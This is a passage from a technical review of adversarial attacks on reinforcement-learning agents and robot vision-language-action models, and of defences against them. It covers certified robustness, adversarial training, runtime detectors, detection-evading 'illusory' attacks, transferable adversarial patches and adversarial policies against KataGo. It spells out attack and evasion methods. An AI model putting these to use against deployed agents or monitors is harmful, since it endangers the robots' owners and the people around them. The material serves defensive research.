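The guarantee ends at about 3.2/255. A larger perturbation may still leave the action unchanged, because the calculation assumes that one perturbation has the worst possible effect on both Q-values at once. To guarantee the action at 8/255, the owner would have to reduce the sensitivity from 20 to just under 8, or widen the gap to more than 1.25. Multiplying every Q-value by ten would not extend the guarantee, since it increases the gap and the sensitivity equally.

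When two actions are nearly tied, the guarantee fails even for tiny perturbations, but switching between them loses little reward. At 1/255, the attacker in this example can only make the victim choose actions whose Q-values in the true state are within 0.16 of the best. If the Q-values are accurate, the victim loses at most 0.16 per step, or about 78 points over 500 steps. At 5/255 the limit rises to 392 points, which would be of little use in a game like CartPole.

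Schott and colleagues describe a policy network with a built-in limit on its sensitivity, so an owner can determine a guarantee from the gap between its outputs. For an ordinary network, a single limit for all states is usually too loose to be useful. Interval bound propagation instead calculates limits for each state by passing a range of values through the network. If a neuron adds two inputs that each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The ranges tend to become wider than necessary with each layer because the method ignores how the inputs vary together. Convex relaxation can give tighter limits but takes more computation.

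### Penalising changes of action near each state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In this model, the attacker replaces the true state s with another state from a permitted set B(s). The agent acts on the false state, but the environment continues from the true one. They proved a limit on the return lost to the strongest attacker:

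greatest loss ≤ α · max_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

D_TV is the total variation distance between the policy's action distributions in the true and false states. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, α is about 19,800, while the discounted return can't exceed 100. The limit is therefore informative only if the distance stays below about 0.005 in every state. Its main use is to justify training the policy to act alike in neighbouring states.

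For a DQN, Zhang and colleagues add this penalty, called the state-adversarial regulariser, to the usual training loss:

R(θ) = Σ_s max{ max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} max_{a ≠ a*} [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

Here a* is the best action in the true state, and c is a small positive margin. For each state in a training batch, the inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that most favours another action over a*. The penalty stops falling once a* leads every other action by at least c throughout B(s). For a PPO policy with continuous actions, the equivalent penalty is the largest squared change in the mean action, scaled by the variance of the action noise.

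The worst perturbation is hard to find exactly, so Zhang and colleagues either search for it with noisy gradient steps or use convex relaxation to calculate an upper bound on the penalty. Policies trained with convex relaxation can also have guarantees for individual actions.

Tests of the DQN version on Atari games used perturbations of size 1/255, computed with ten steps of PGD, the iterated form of FGSM. The regularised policies in the table used convex relaxation.

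| Game | Ordinary DQN | Ordinary DQN, attacked | Regularised DQN | Regularised DQN, attacked | Actions guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |

In Pong, the calculation guaranteed that no perturbation of this size could change the policy's action at any step of the test episodes. Because the first action can't change, neither can the next true state, and so on through the game. No attack of this size could therefore have affected those games, even a transferred attack built using a perfect copy of the policy.

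A single step without a guarantee breaks this chain, because a different action can lead to states that nobody has checked. In a fourth game, RoadRunner, only 47.5% of actions had a guarantee. The average score in tests was still about 44,700 both with and without the attack, but this does not prove that the score would hold under other attacks. Zhang and colleagues considered a guaranteed return impossible for most tasks.

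Later researchers have tried to certify more. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point to methods based on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the observations and derives a guarantee from the policy's behaviour under that noise. They also mention newer work on smoothing methods that overestimate robustness. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) also seeks guarantees.

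### Training on attacks

An obvious alternative is to train the policy under attack. *Certifying Lower Bounds* describes an early method by Behzadan and Munir, who periodically added perturbed states to a DQN's replay buffer. They chose perturbations that maximised the error in the network's value predictions.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this kind of training often made policies worse. A Pong DQN attacked on half of its training frames scored 10 in normal play, down from 21, and still lost every point under attack. A PPO policy for the Hopper robot fell from 3,168 to 174 in normal operation. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such training is difficult because perturbations compound over an episode. A strong attack can therefore make the task unsolvable and leave the agent with nothing useful to learn from, while a weak one produces little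 robustness.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses a gentler method that closely resembles a transfer attack. It computes FGSM or PGD perturbations on a pretrained, frozen policy, then replaces a fraction of each training batch with the perturbed observations. It also applies the state-adversarial regulariser and a second penalty that discourages abrupt changes in the policy's output. Because the attack stays fixed, the policy doesn't have to adapt to an attacker that changes with it.

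An owner could use surrogates from their own security tests as the frozen policies. Several would be better than one, since a policy might learn to resist perturbations from one network but remain vulnerable to those from another.

Other methods train the attacker as well. Against a fixed policy, choosing perturbations is a reinforcement-learning problem in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's. In SA-RL, the attacker learns to choose the perturbation directly. In PA-AD, it learns which way to push the victim's action, then uses a gradient step to find a perturbation that does so. During training, the owner alternates between improving the attacker and improving the policy.

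Learned attackers consider how a perturbation affects later steps, which FGSM does not, but they have difficulty with images. Huang, Jin and colleagues, in their paper on the SEBA attack, point out that an attacker has to choose more than 20,000 numbers to perturb one small colour image. On a simulated walker controlled from images, the return fell from 944 to 631 under an attacker that learned to choose perturbations directly, and to 36 under SEBA. A policy trained against the weaker attacker may therefore not learn to resist the stronger one.

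### Training on a worst-case estimate

RADIAL avoids running attacks by using interval bound propagation to calculate the range each Q-value could take under a permitted perturbation. It then penalises overlap between the range for the chosen action and the ranges for the others. The penalty gives more weight to overlaps between actions with very different Q-values, since confusing those would reduce the return most.

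WocaR estimates the policy's return under the worst attack and trains the policy to raise it along with the ordinary return. It calculates this estimate backwards from later rewards, as Q-learning does, but uses the lowest-valued action that a permitted perturbation could make the agent take. There is therefore no need to train a separate attacker. The estimate is a true lower limit only if the learned values are accurate, which nobody can normally guarantee for a neural network.

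Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary training also reduces the wrong error. A DQN reduces its average error over the states it visits, so it can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in small regions nearby, which are the regions an attacker looks for. The researchers prove that learning an optimal robust policy requires reducing the largest error, and their method, CAR-RL, trains on an approximation of that error.

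### What robustness costs in normal operation

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which robustness and performance conflict. In an environment with three states, an attacker can make any state look like any other. The best ordinary policy earns 100 without an attack and 0 with one. A policy that chooses actions at random earns 50 either way, because it ignores the observation.

Li, Zhang and colleagues reply that real attackers rarely have this much power. They consider only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged, and prove that the best policy without an attack is then also the best policy under attack. They argue that this condition holds in all but very few states of complex tasks. Both results can be true because the first attacker hides information the agent needs and the second does not. If an attacker can shift a car's position reading far enough to hide a nearby wall,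 the car has to slow down to be safe, however it was trained.

Even when a policy could be both robust and effective, it is hard to find in practice. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained PPO policies for four simulated robots against the strongest attacker they could approximate. These policies lost between 32% and 72% of their normal return. Under the strongest attacks, training can get stuck at a robust policy that performs poorly, because every small change towards a better one first makes the policy more vulnerable. In a simple example in the paper, training got stuck this way from about a third of starting policies.

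The paper's own method, BARPO, trains the policy against an attacker that tries to change its actions as much as possible, without directly minimising the policy's return. BARPO also includes the ordinary training objective. Each table cell gives the normal return, followed by the lowest average return under six attacks.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
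| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Strongest attacker | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| State-adversarial regulariser | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
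| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BARPO had the highest worst-case return on all four robots. Its normal return was higher than ordinary PPO's on two of them and only 4% and 7% lower on the others. The protection is far from complete, because the worst attack still reduced BARPO's return by between 34% and 64%. Under the SA-RL attack on Ant, the state-adversarial regulariser did better than BARPO, with a return of 4,227 compared with 3,367.

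Robust training can also improve normal performance. On Humanoid, a simulated body with 376 inputs, Zhang and colleagues' regulariser raised PPO's normal return from 5,271 to 6,624 and its lowest return under five attacks from 884 to 6,074.

Newer training methods from 2026 include Andam and colleagues' importance-sampling approach and, for Q-learning, the method in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* derives new limits on how much attacks can harm policies trained with a regulariser. BARPO is therefore a strong baseline for an owner choosing a method now, but not necessarily the best available.

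### How estimates fall when attacks improve

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues' regularised Walker2d policy kept a return of 2,468 under the strongest of their five attacks. Li, Lv and colleagues trained policies with the same regulariser and tested them against newer attacks, one of which, PA-AD, reduced the return to 997. The policies were different, but their returns without an attack were almost equal, so the stronger attack probably explains most of the gap.

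Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, found a larger contrast when they attacked DreamerV3, an agent that keeps a running memory of what it has seen, on a simulated walker with perturbations of up to 24/255. Zhang and colleagues' MAD attack, which changes the current action as much as it can, reduced the agent's return by 1.84%, while the CIVA attack reduced it by 26.07%. CIVA uses the victim's value estimates to find 32 patterns that lower the predicted return, then blends them smoothly from frame to frame so that their effect builds up in the agent's memory.

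CIVA requires the victim's weights, so its result doesn't show how much a thief with a copy could achieve.

### Robust policies attacked from other models

Most tests of robust policies use the victim's own gradients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2021) instead tested whether perturbations carry over between Atari games. Korkmaz computed a perturbation in a single randomly chosen state of one game, then added it to every frame of another. She kept the perturbation to a size at which random noise had little effect.

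A perturbation computed on an ordinary policy for the game CrazyClimber reduced the performance of adversarially trained policies by 54.6% in RoadRunner and 65.9% in Pong. The attacker needed neither a copy of the victim nor a policy for the same game. Korkmaz concludes that different games share features that are useful for choosing actions but easy to disturb, and that adversarial training doesn't stop policies from relying on them.

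This doesn't contradict the guarantee for Pong, because Korkmaz limited the perturbation's total length, not the change to each pixel. Changing all 28,224 input pixels by 1/255 gives a length of about 0.66, and so does changing a single pixel by 168 brightness levels. A perturbation of this length could lower the return of a policy with a guarantee at 1/255 only if it changed at least one pixel by more than one level.

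The effect of robust training can also vary by task. Under Fan and colleagues' surrogate-based attack, it reduced the harm to cars driving in a circle but increased the harm to drones in a corridor.

### Larger changes and patches

A guarantee at 1/255 doesn't cover an attacker who can change each pixel by more than that. At 8/255, SEBA reduced the scores of agents without robust training from 21 to 3 in Pong, from 34 to 10 in Freeway and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien. These results show that attackers have a reason to exceed the sizes at which guarantees are available, but they don't show how well a regularised policy would do.

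The policy's owner has to choose the size of the perturbations used in training before knowing what an attacker can do. Training on larger perturbations covers more attacks, but makes the task harder to learn and the guarantees harder to prove. An attacker who has broken into the software that passes images to the policy may be limited only by the risk of detection.

A sticker or patch changes only a few pixels but can change them completely. In the worked example, a full change to one pixel has a size of 1, so the limit on how far the gap can shrink is 40, which is too large to be useful for a gap of 0.5. This matters particularly for transferred attacks because changes to a few pixels usually transferred well in Huang, Papernot and colleagues' tests. An owner worried about patches would need to define B(s) as the set of images with a patch anywhere in them and train against that set.

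An attacker can also change the image in ways that fit the scene. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guides the perturbation with diffusion models, a type of image generator. A generated image can look natural and still differ from the real one by many brightness levels.

### Brightness, blur and Korkmaz's criticism

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, argues that adversarial training can make policies more fragile when the image changes in ordinary ways. Korkmaz compared standard double DQN policies with ones trained using RADIAL or the state-adversarial regulariser. The table shows how much of its score each policy lost, where 100% means the score fell to the game's minimum.

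| Change to the image | BankHeist, regulariser | BankHeist, RADIAL | BankHeist, ordinary | Pong, regulariser | Pong, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 88% | 96% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blur | 0.3% | 99% | 98% | 81% | 90% | 100% |
| Rotation by 1.4° or 3° | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Shift by one or two pixels | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

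Nearly every change ruined every policy, so robust training usually gave no protection. The table alone doesn't show that robust training made policies more vulnerable. Korkmaz had chosen the settings to damage ordinary policies, so the robustly trained ones could hardly do much worse, and the regulariser protected the BankHeist policy almost completely against blur.

Varying the size of each change gives stronger evidence. When Korkmaz raised the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 units, the adversarially trained policy's performance collapsed, while the ordinary policy's barely fell. The ordinary policy was also less fragile over a wide range of other settings. Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, whereas brightness and perspective changes affect its broad structure. Training that concentrates on fine detail may make the policy more sensitive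 to changes in broad structure.

Arguably, these methods were never claimed to protect against such changes. If brightness is measured in the usual 255 levels, even the smallest harmful increase changed every pixel by three times as much as the perturbations in Zhang and colleagues' Atari tests. Their Pong guarantee, which covers changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, would still hold. Korkmaz argues that the largest change to a pixel is a poor measure of what matters. On a measure designed to match human judgement, the brightness and contrast change in BankHeist was only about half as large as an adversarial perturbation that did similar damage.

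Li, Zhang and colleagues cite Korkmaz's result as evidence that the best robust agents remain vulnerable, but still define robustness by a limit on the perturbation. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the criticism that certified adversarial training limits how well policies generalise.

Brightness changes matter for a robot with a camera, but not for a policy that reads joint angles from a cable. A passing cloud could shift the camera image by a few brightness levels, and an attacker could do the same with a lamp, without a surrogate. The robot's owner should test brightness, blur and small camera movements on both the robust policy and the ordinary one it would replace, and include any change that causes problems in the next round of training.

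## Checking observations for attacks while the agent runs

Robust training helps much less once an attacker exceeds the perturbation size used in training. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) attacked a Pong DQN that Zhang and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of 1/255 per pixel. The agent still won every point when each pixel could change by 0.01 (about 2.5/255), but at 0.02 it lost heavily under all five attacks.

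As a second defence, an owner can check observations for attacks while the agent runs. The check has to be fast, because an Atari game at 60 frames a second leaves about 16 milliseconds between frames, and a robot that acts 100 times a second leaves 10 milliseconds between actions.

### What the agent does after an alarm

The simplest response to a suspect observation is to ignore it. Schott and colleagues note that this suits tasks where observations arrive continuously and the agent doesn't have to act on every one. Ignoring observations fails if the attacker corrupts all of them, because the agent then has nothing to act on.

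The agent can also stop after an alarm. In Tekgul and Marchal's Pong test, an undefended DQN lost all ten games under every attack, while one that suspended the game after an alarm lost none. However, suspended games counted as not lost, and an attacker who only wanted to interrupt the agent would have succeeded. A robot arm can usually stop safely, but a drone in flight or a robot in mid-stride can't. Those machines need a fallback controller that works without the suspect sensor, and Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Illusory Attacks* that real systems may not have a contingency option.

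A third response is to repair the observation. Visual Foresight, an early method, predicts the current frame from the previous three frames and the agent's actions. If the observed frame leads to a suspiciously different choice of action than the predicted frame, the agent takes the action chosen for the predicted frame. In Pong, with perturbations of 0.01, this fully restored the DQN's score of 21 under FGSM. Against four attacks that add one fixed pattern to the frames, the score stayed between −21 and 0.7. The earlier frames contain the same pattern, so the predicted frame may contain it too.

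Fixed patterns are also practical for an attacker, who can compute them in advance and add them in 0.027 milliseconds without altering the agent's memory. Tekgul and Marchal used the victim's weights to compute theirs, but they plan to extract a copy of the victim's policy first and compute transferable patterns on the copy.

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, use two recurrent networks to detect and repair perturbed observations in simulated robots. The first learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations, and raises an alarm if any component of its output differs too much from the incoming observation. The second learns to turn perturbed observations back into clean ones. It trains on perturbed recordings of normal operation, so the robot never has to run under attack and risk a fall.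 The policy doesn't change, so when there is no attack, only false alarms can affect its performance. Under four kinds of attack, policies with this defence did about as well as adversarially trained policies.

### Unusual sequences of actions

Tekgul and Marchal's own detector, AD³, looks at the agent's actions instead of its observations. An agent's next action usually depends on its last one in a consistent way, and an attack disrupts the pattern. AD³ works in three steps:

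1. Over 12 normal episodes, it counts how often each action follows each other action.
2. Over 24 more normal episodes, it measures how far a single episode strays from those frequencies, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and sets a threshold near the top of that range.
3. During operation, it updates the frequencies for the current episode and raises an alarm if the divergence stays above the threshold for most of a set period.

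AD³ made no errors in Pong. In Freeway it made none in 12 of 15 combinations of agent and attack. In the worst combination it missed half the attacked episodes, but the attack changed few actions and the agent's return stayed high. Breakout was harder because attacked games can end after only 112 steps. For the DQN agent, about 30% of alarms were false under four attacks, and 80% under the fifth. Each figure comes from ten episodes. The results are probably optimistic, because Tekgul and Marchal picked the settings that best separated normal from attacked episodes for each agent and game, and an owner who hasn't seen the attack can't do that.

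AD³ is also slow to raise an alarm. In Pong, it skips the first 400 actions and then monitors the next 200. The agent chooses 15 actions a second, so an alarm takes more than half a minute. By comparison, Behzadan and Hsu's timed attack on CartPole makes the pole fall in about 14 steps. An attacker who knows about AD³ can also interfere less often to avoid detection, though this does less damage.

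### Curvature around a perturbed state

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, check each observation separately. Let J(s) be the policy's loss in state s when its own preferred action counts as correct. The method moves the observation by a tiny step η in the direction of the gradient's signs, and measures how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction:

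L(s) = J(s + η) − [ J(s) + ∇J(s) · η ]

L is negative where the loss curves downwards. It was generally negative in ordinary states and clearly higher in perturbed ones. This is because perturbed states, unlike ordinary ones, come from an attacker's search around one state for a point where the policy prefers a wrong action. The search is unlikely to end where the loss curves steeply downwards, because it could still improve by moving on.

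The owner records the average and spread of L during a normal run, then flags any state whose L is too far from the average. This takes one gradient calculation and two evaluations of the policy, and needs no examples of attacks. The table shows the share of perturbed states flagged across seven Atari games when 1% of normal states are wrongly flagged.

| Attack | Lowest of seven games | Highest of seven games |
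|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.4% | 100% |
| DeepFool, which seeks the nearest point where the action changes | 86.0% | 99.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, which keeps the total change small | 71.3% | 98.8% |
| Elastic-net, which also favours changing few pixels | 68.7% | 94.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, adapted to keep L low | 38.1% | 84.9% |

The adapted attack had to keep at least 90% of its effect on the policy's performance. An attacker who accepted a weaker effect could probably avoid detection more often.

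Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen computed the perturbations on the victim itself. In a transfer attack, the attacker searches the surrogate's loss for a perturbation, so the argument about curvature applies less directly to the victim's loss. An owner should test this detector with perturbations computed on surrogates before relying on it against transfer attacks.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) also uses a measure of uncertainty to score individual steps, but it looks for backdoors, which are triggers planted in the policy during training.

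### Attacks that keep the observations plausible

He and colleagues report that their temporal attack evaded two general-purpose detectors. Franzmeyer and colleagues went further and built a limit on detectability into the attack:

KL( normal sequences ‖ sequences under attack ) ≤ ε

The sequences contain everything the victim observes and does. If ε is zero, no detector that relies on them can do better than guessing.

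In a one-step example, a task starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two-thirds of the time. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reverses these frequencies, which a detector can notice over many episodes. If the attacker instead always shows B when the state is A, but shows A only half the time when the state is B, the victim still sees A a third of the time. The victim's expected return falls from 1 to 1/6, compared with 0 under the detectable attack.

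In a longer task, the attacker shows the victim a plausible false starting state, then uses a simulator to work out what would follow from each of the victim's actions and shows it those results. The victim balances a simulated pole that obeys the correct physics while the real pole falls.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested learned attacks of this kind on four simulated control tasks, against a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate. The detector caught older types of attack almost every time but rarely caught these. Ten human viewers couldn't reliably tell them from normal operation either. The attacker needs a simulator and extensive control of the sensor feed, so a sticker in front of a camera wouldn't be enough. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software checks may not be enough and that owners may need to secure the hardware. A trusted second sensor would also help, because the attacker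 would have to make the false observations agree with that sensor's readings.

### Patches made on a public robot model

Developers of vision-language-action models for robots often start from a public model and fine-tune it on private recordings. An attacker can use the public model as a surrogate, optimise an adversarial patch on it, and place the patch in view of a robot running a private version. Defences against copying don't help here because the attacker doesn't need to copy the private model.

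Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, optimised seven such patches on one of four sets of simulated tasks. The patches cut the OpenVLA model's success rate from 53–78% to 0–10% across all four sets. The π₀ model was harder to attack. One patch cut its success rate to 8–40%, but two others transferred weakly and left it as high as 97% on one set.

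The models extract features from each part of the image. One patch, optimised only to cause wrong actions, produced features like those of the robot's own arm, as if a second arm had appeared. Another patch suppressed the features of the real arm. In both cases, the features no longer showed correctly where the arm was. Adding a picture of a second arm to the image alone reduced OpenVLA's success rate to between 1% and 7%.

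These models learn largely from demonstrations rather than rewards, so the results are evidence about robot policies in general. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, found similar weaknesses in five methods of learning from demonstrations. Perturbations computed on a policy trained with one method reduced the success of policies trained with other methods by up to 88%, 99% and 100% on three tasks. The policies also received joint readings, but changing only the images was enough to make them fail.

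### Comparing the image with the joint sensors

Wang and colleagues' defence makes explicit use of the joint readings, in four steps:

1. It calculates where the wrist, palm and gripper are from the joint angles and the manufacturer's 3D shapes. Using the camera's calibration, it then marks the image tiles where they should appear.
2. It compares each tile's features with typical robot features and typical background features, both taken from 1,000 clean frames per task set. The more robot-like a tile is, the larger its share of a total weight of 1.
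3. It calculates how far this weight lies from the expected tiles, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.
4. After an alarm, it finds the tiles outside the expected robot area that contribute most to the discrepancy. It hides them from the rest of the vision network one at a time until the discrepancy falls below the threshold or it reaches a limit.

The discrepancy score in step 3 is:

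D = √( Σₖ πₖ · dₖ² )

Here πₖ is tile k's share of the weight, and dₖ is its distance from the nearest expected robot tile. If 1% of the weight is two tiles away from the arm, D is 0.2 tile widths. If 10% is on a patch six tiles away, D is 1.9 tile widths.

The researchers set the threshold without using any attacks. They pasted random noise patches on clean images and chose a threshold at which fewer than 5% of the patched images caused an alarm. The check then flagged 97.8% of attacked images and 1.7% of clean images on OpenVLA, and 93.8% and 0.9% on π₀.

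Five image-only detectors did well against many of the patches, and one slightly outperformed the new check on π₀. They did much worse when the attack was a natural-looking picture of a second arm. On OpenVLA, four of the five performed close to chance.

The next table shows how often the robots completed their tasks. The ranges cover eight attacks on OpenVLA and four on π₀, including the picture of a second arm, with 100 episodes for each task set.

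| Task set | OpenVLA, no attack | OpenVLA, attacked | OpenVLA, attacked with defence | π₀, no attack | π₀, attacked | π₀, attacked with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 78% | 0–6% | 58–69% | 95% | 12–72% | 83–94% |
| Object | 73% | 0–7% | 64–75% | 95% | 25–97% | 95–98% |
| Goal | 68% | 0–10% | 66–71% | 93% | 36–94% | 81–94% |
| Long | 53% | 0–7% | 40–51% | 85% | 8–70% | 73–84% |

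The researchers also tested OpenVLA on a real robot arm, which had to place a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defence on, the check detected the patch in all 20 trials and the arm completed the task in 16. The test covered only one task and one patch, and the published false-alarm rates come only from simulation.

One adaptive attack on OpenVLA tried to leave the robot's features unchanged, and another included D in its objective. In each case, whenever the constraint was strong enough to work, the patch did little more harm than random noise. Both were variants of a single attack on one task set, so other approaches might do better.

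### What the check has to trust

The comparison is only as reliable as the joint readings, the robot's 3D model and the camera calibration. Someone who can only place a patch in the scene can't alter any of these. An intruder in the robot's software might alter both the images and the joint readings so that they agree. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists sensor spoofing and insecure communication channels among the traditional threats to robots. Owners who use this check should therefore send joint readings by a separate, authenticated route.

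Accidental faults can also disrupt the check. Turning the camera by 5 degrees without recalibrating it raised the discrepancy enough that an image from the turned camera scored higher than a normal one about 95% of the time. The owner would want to know that the camera had moved, but hiding parts of the image wouldn't fix the problem. Changes in lighting and background affected the check much less.

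The method may miss a patch on the gripper itself, because tiles inside the expected robot area count as zero distance away and step 4 never hides them. Detection remained good when patches were only one or two tiles from that area, but Wang and colleagues report no results for patches inside it.

### Attacks that leave the robot's appearance alone

Wang and colleagues concede that their defence can't stop an attack that changes the model's perception of an object but not of the robot. They expect such attacks to need detailed knowledge of the task and therefore to transfer less well.

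*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that expectation. The attacker places a patch under an object the robot has to handle, and can target a different object by moving the patch. A patch optimised on one robot model cut another model's average success rate from 99% to 42%, while a random patch left it at 92%. Nobody appears to have tested whether the consistency check would catch the optimised patch, but it might, since Wang and colleagues found robot-like features in a patch optimised only to cause wrong actions.

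Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary objects but steer a robot towards an action the attacker chooses. One version needs only the victim's predicted actions, and the attack also worked on a real robot arm. Detectors that look for strange textures could easily miss such a patch. The consistency check doesn't depend on texture, but it would help only if the patch disturbed the robot's features.

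CertVLA, another 2026 defence, hides different parts of the image in turn and checks whether the resulting actions agree, without relying on the robot's appearance. Wang and colleagues point out that this means running the model several times for each decision, which may be too slow for some robots.

### What false alarms cost in a control loop

False alarms add up here as quickly as they do in query monitoring. At a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, a robot that processes ten images a second would have a false alarm about every six seconds. If each one stopped the arm, the robot would get little done. Hiding a few tiles disrupts the task much less. Wang and colleagues' defence changed the success rate without an attack by no more than three percentage points in any task set.

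An owner who wants the agent to stop or switch controllers during an attack can reduce false stops by waiting for several alarms. Suppose a robot acts 100 times a second and its detector has a 1% false-alarm rate, with independent errors. If the robot stops only when at least three observations in a block of ten raise an alarm, false stops fall from one a second to about one every 15 minutes. Even if the detector flags only 38% of perturbed observations, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's worst result, the robot would still stop about 80% of the time when all ten observations are perturbed.

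Neighbouring observations are similar, so false alarms tend to cluster and the improvement would be smaller in practice. An attacker who perturbs only two observations in each block would almost never trigger a stop.

Attackers can also trigger alarms on purpose. If a robot stops whenever its camera and joint sensor readings don't match, anyone may be able to halt it by holding up a picture of a robot arm. A machine in a public place may be safer if it first hides the suspect image tiles and slows down, then stops only if the mismatch persists.

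## Defending against opponents trained on a model of the agent

An attacker who shares an environment with an agent may not need to tamper with its sensors. A rival in a game, or another car at a junction, can behave in ways that the agent sees correctly but handles badly. Researchers call the rule that controls such a participant an adversarial policy. Like the learned perturbations in SA-RL, it is trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed victim and rewarded when the victim fails.

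Training such an opponent takes many games against the victim. An operator can run as many as needed in private. An attacker who can only play the victim on the owner's server may need a copy to practise against, and can also use the copy to find the moves that disturb the victim most.

### Where the surrogate enters

In 2021, Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented an attack that learns a model of the victim while playing against it. The attacker can see what the victim observes and does, but not its weights. One network learns from the recorded games to imitate the victim's actions, and another learns to predict what the victim will observe next. The attacker's policy trains with PPO and an extra term in its objective:

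λ · ( ‖F(ô) − a‖ − ‖ô − o‖ )

Here o and a are the victim's recorded observation and action, ô is the observation predicted if the attacker had just moved differently, and F is the network that imitates the victim. The term is large when a small change in the victim's observation causes a large change in its action. The attacker's aim is much the same as in an FGSM attack, but it has to change the observation by moving. The weight λ is highest when the gradient of the imitating network shows that the victim's action depends heavily on what the attacker is doing.

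The tests used a simulated game in which one humanoid robot tries to run past another, and a version of Pong. The attacker won about 60% of the running games and all of the Pong games. An earlier method by Gleave and colleagues, which uses no surrogate, won 50% and 90%. In the running game, the new attacker reached a 50% win rate after 11 million training steps instead of 20 million. With a constant λ it did no better than the earlier method, and with random weights it won only about 40%. The surrogate therefore helped mainly because the attacker could use it to decide when to interfere, as in Behzadan and Hsu's timed attack on CartPole.

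In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023) also train an imitator of the victim as part of the attack, and report better results than earlier methods in four simulated robot games. But Wu and colleagues' results suggest that making the surrogate less accurate would help little by itself, since the attacker won half the running games without one. Limiting how many games a stranger can play would hinder both methods, at least until the attacker had a copy good enough to practise on.

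Wu and colleagues also retrained the victim on its games against the attacker. The victim learned to beat that attacker but could no longer beat ordinary opponents.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

The most thorough tests of defences come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network proposes and evaluates moves, and a search explores how the game might continue. The amount of search is measured in visits per move.

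The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network but could not see its weights. It searched before each move, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required no surrogate because KataGo is public, but an attacker facing a private program would have to use a copy of the network instead.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. With a hand-written rule limiting when it could pass, KataGo won all 1,000 games against this attacker.

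The researchers then trained a second attacker against KataGo with the rule. This attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million, which takes over an hour per move. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing well.

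The attacker also played two programs it had never trained against, while still using KataGo's network to predict their moves. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win almost no games against them.

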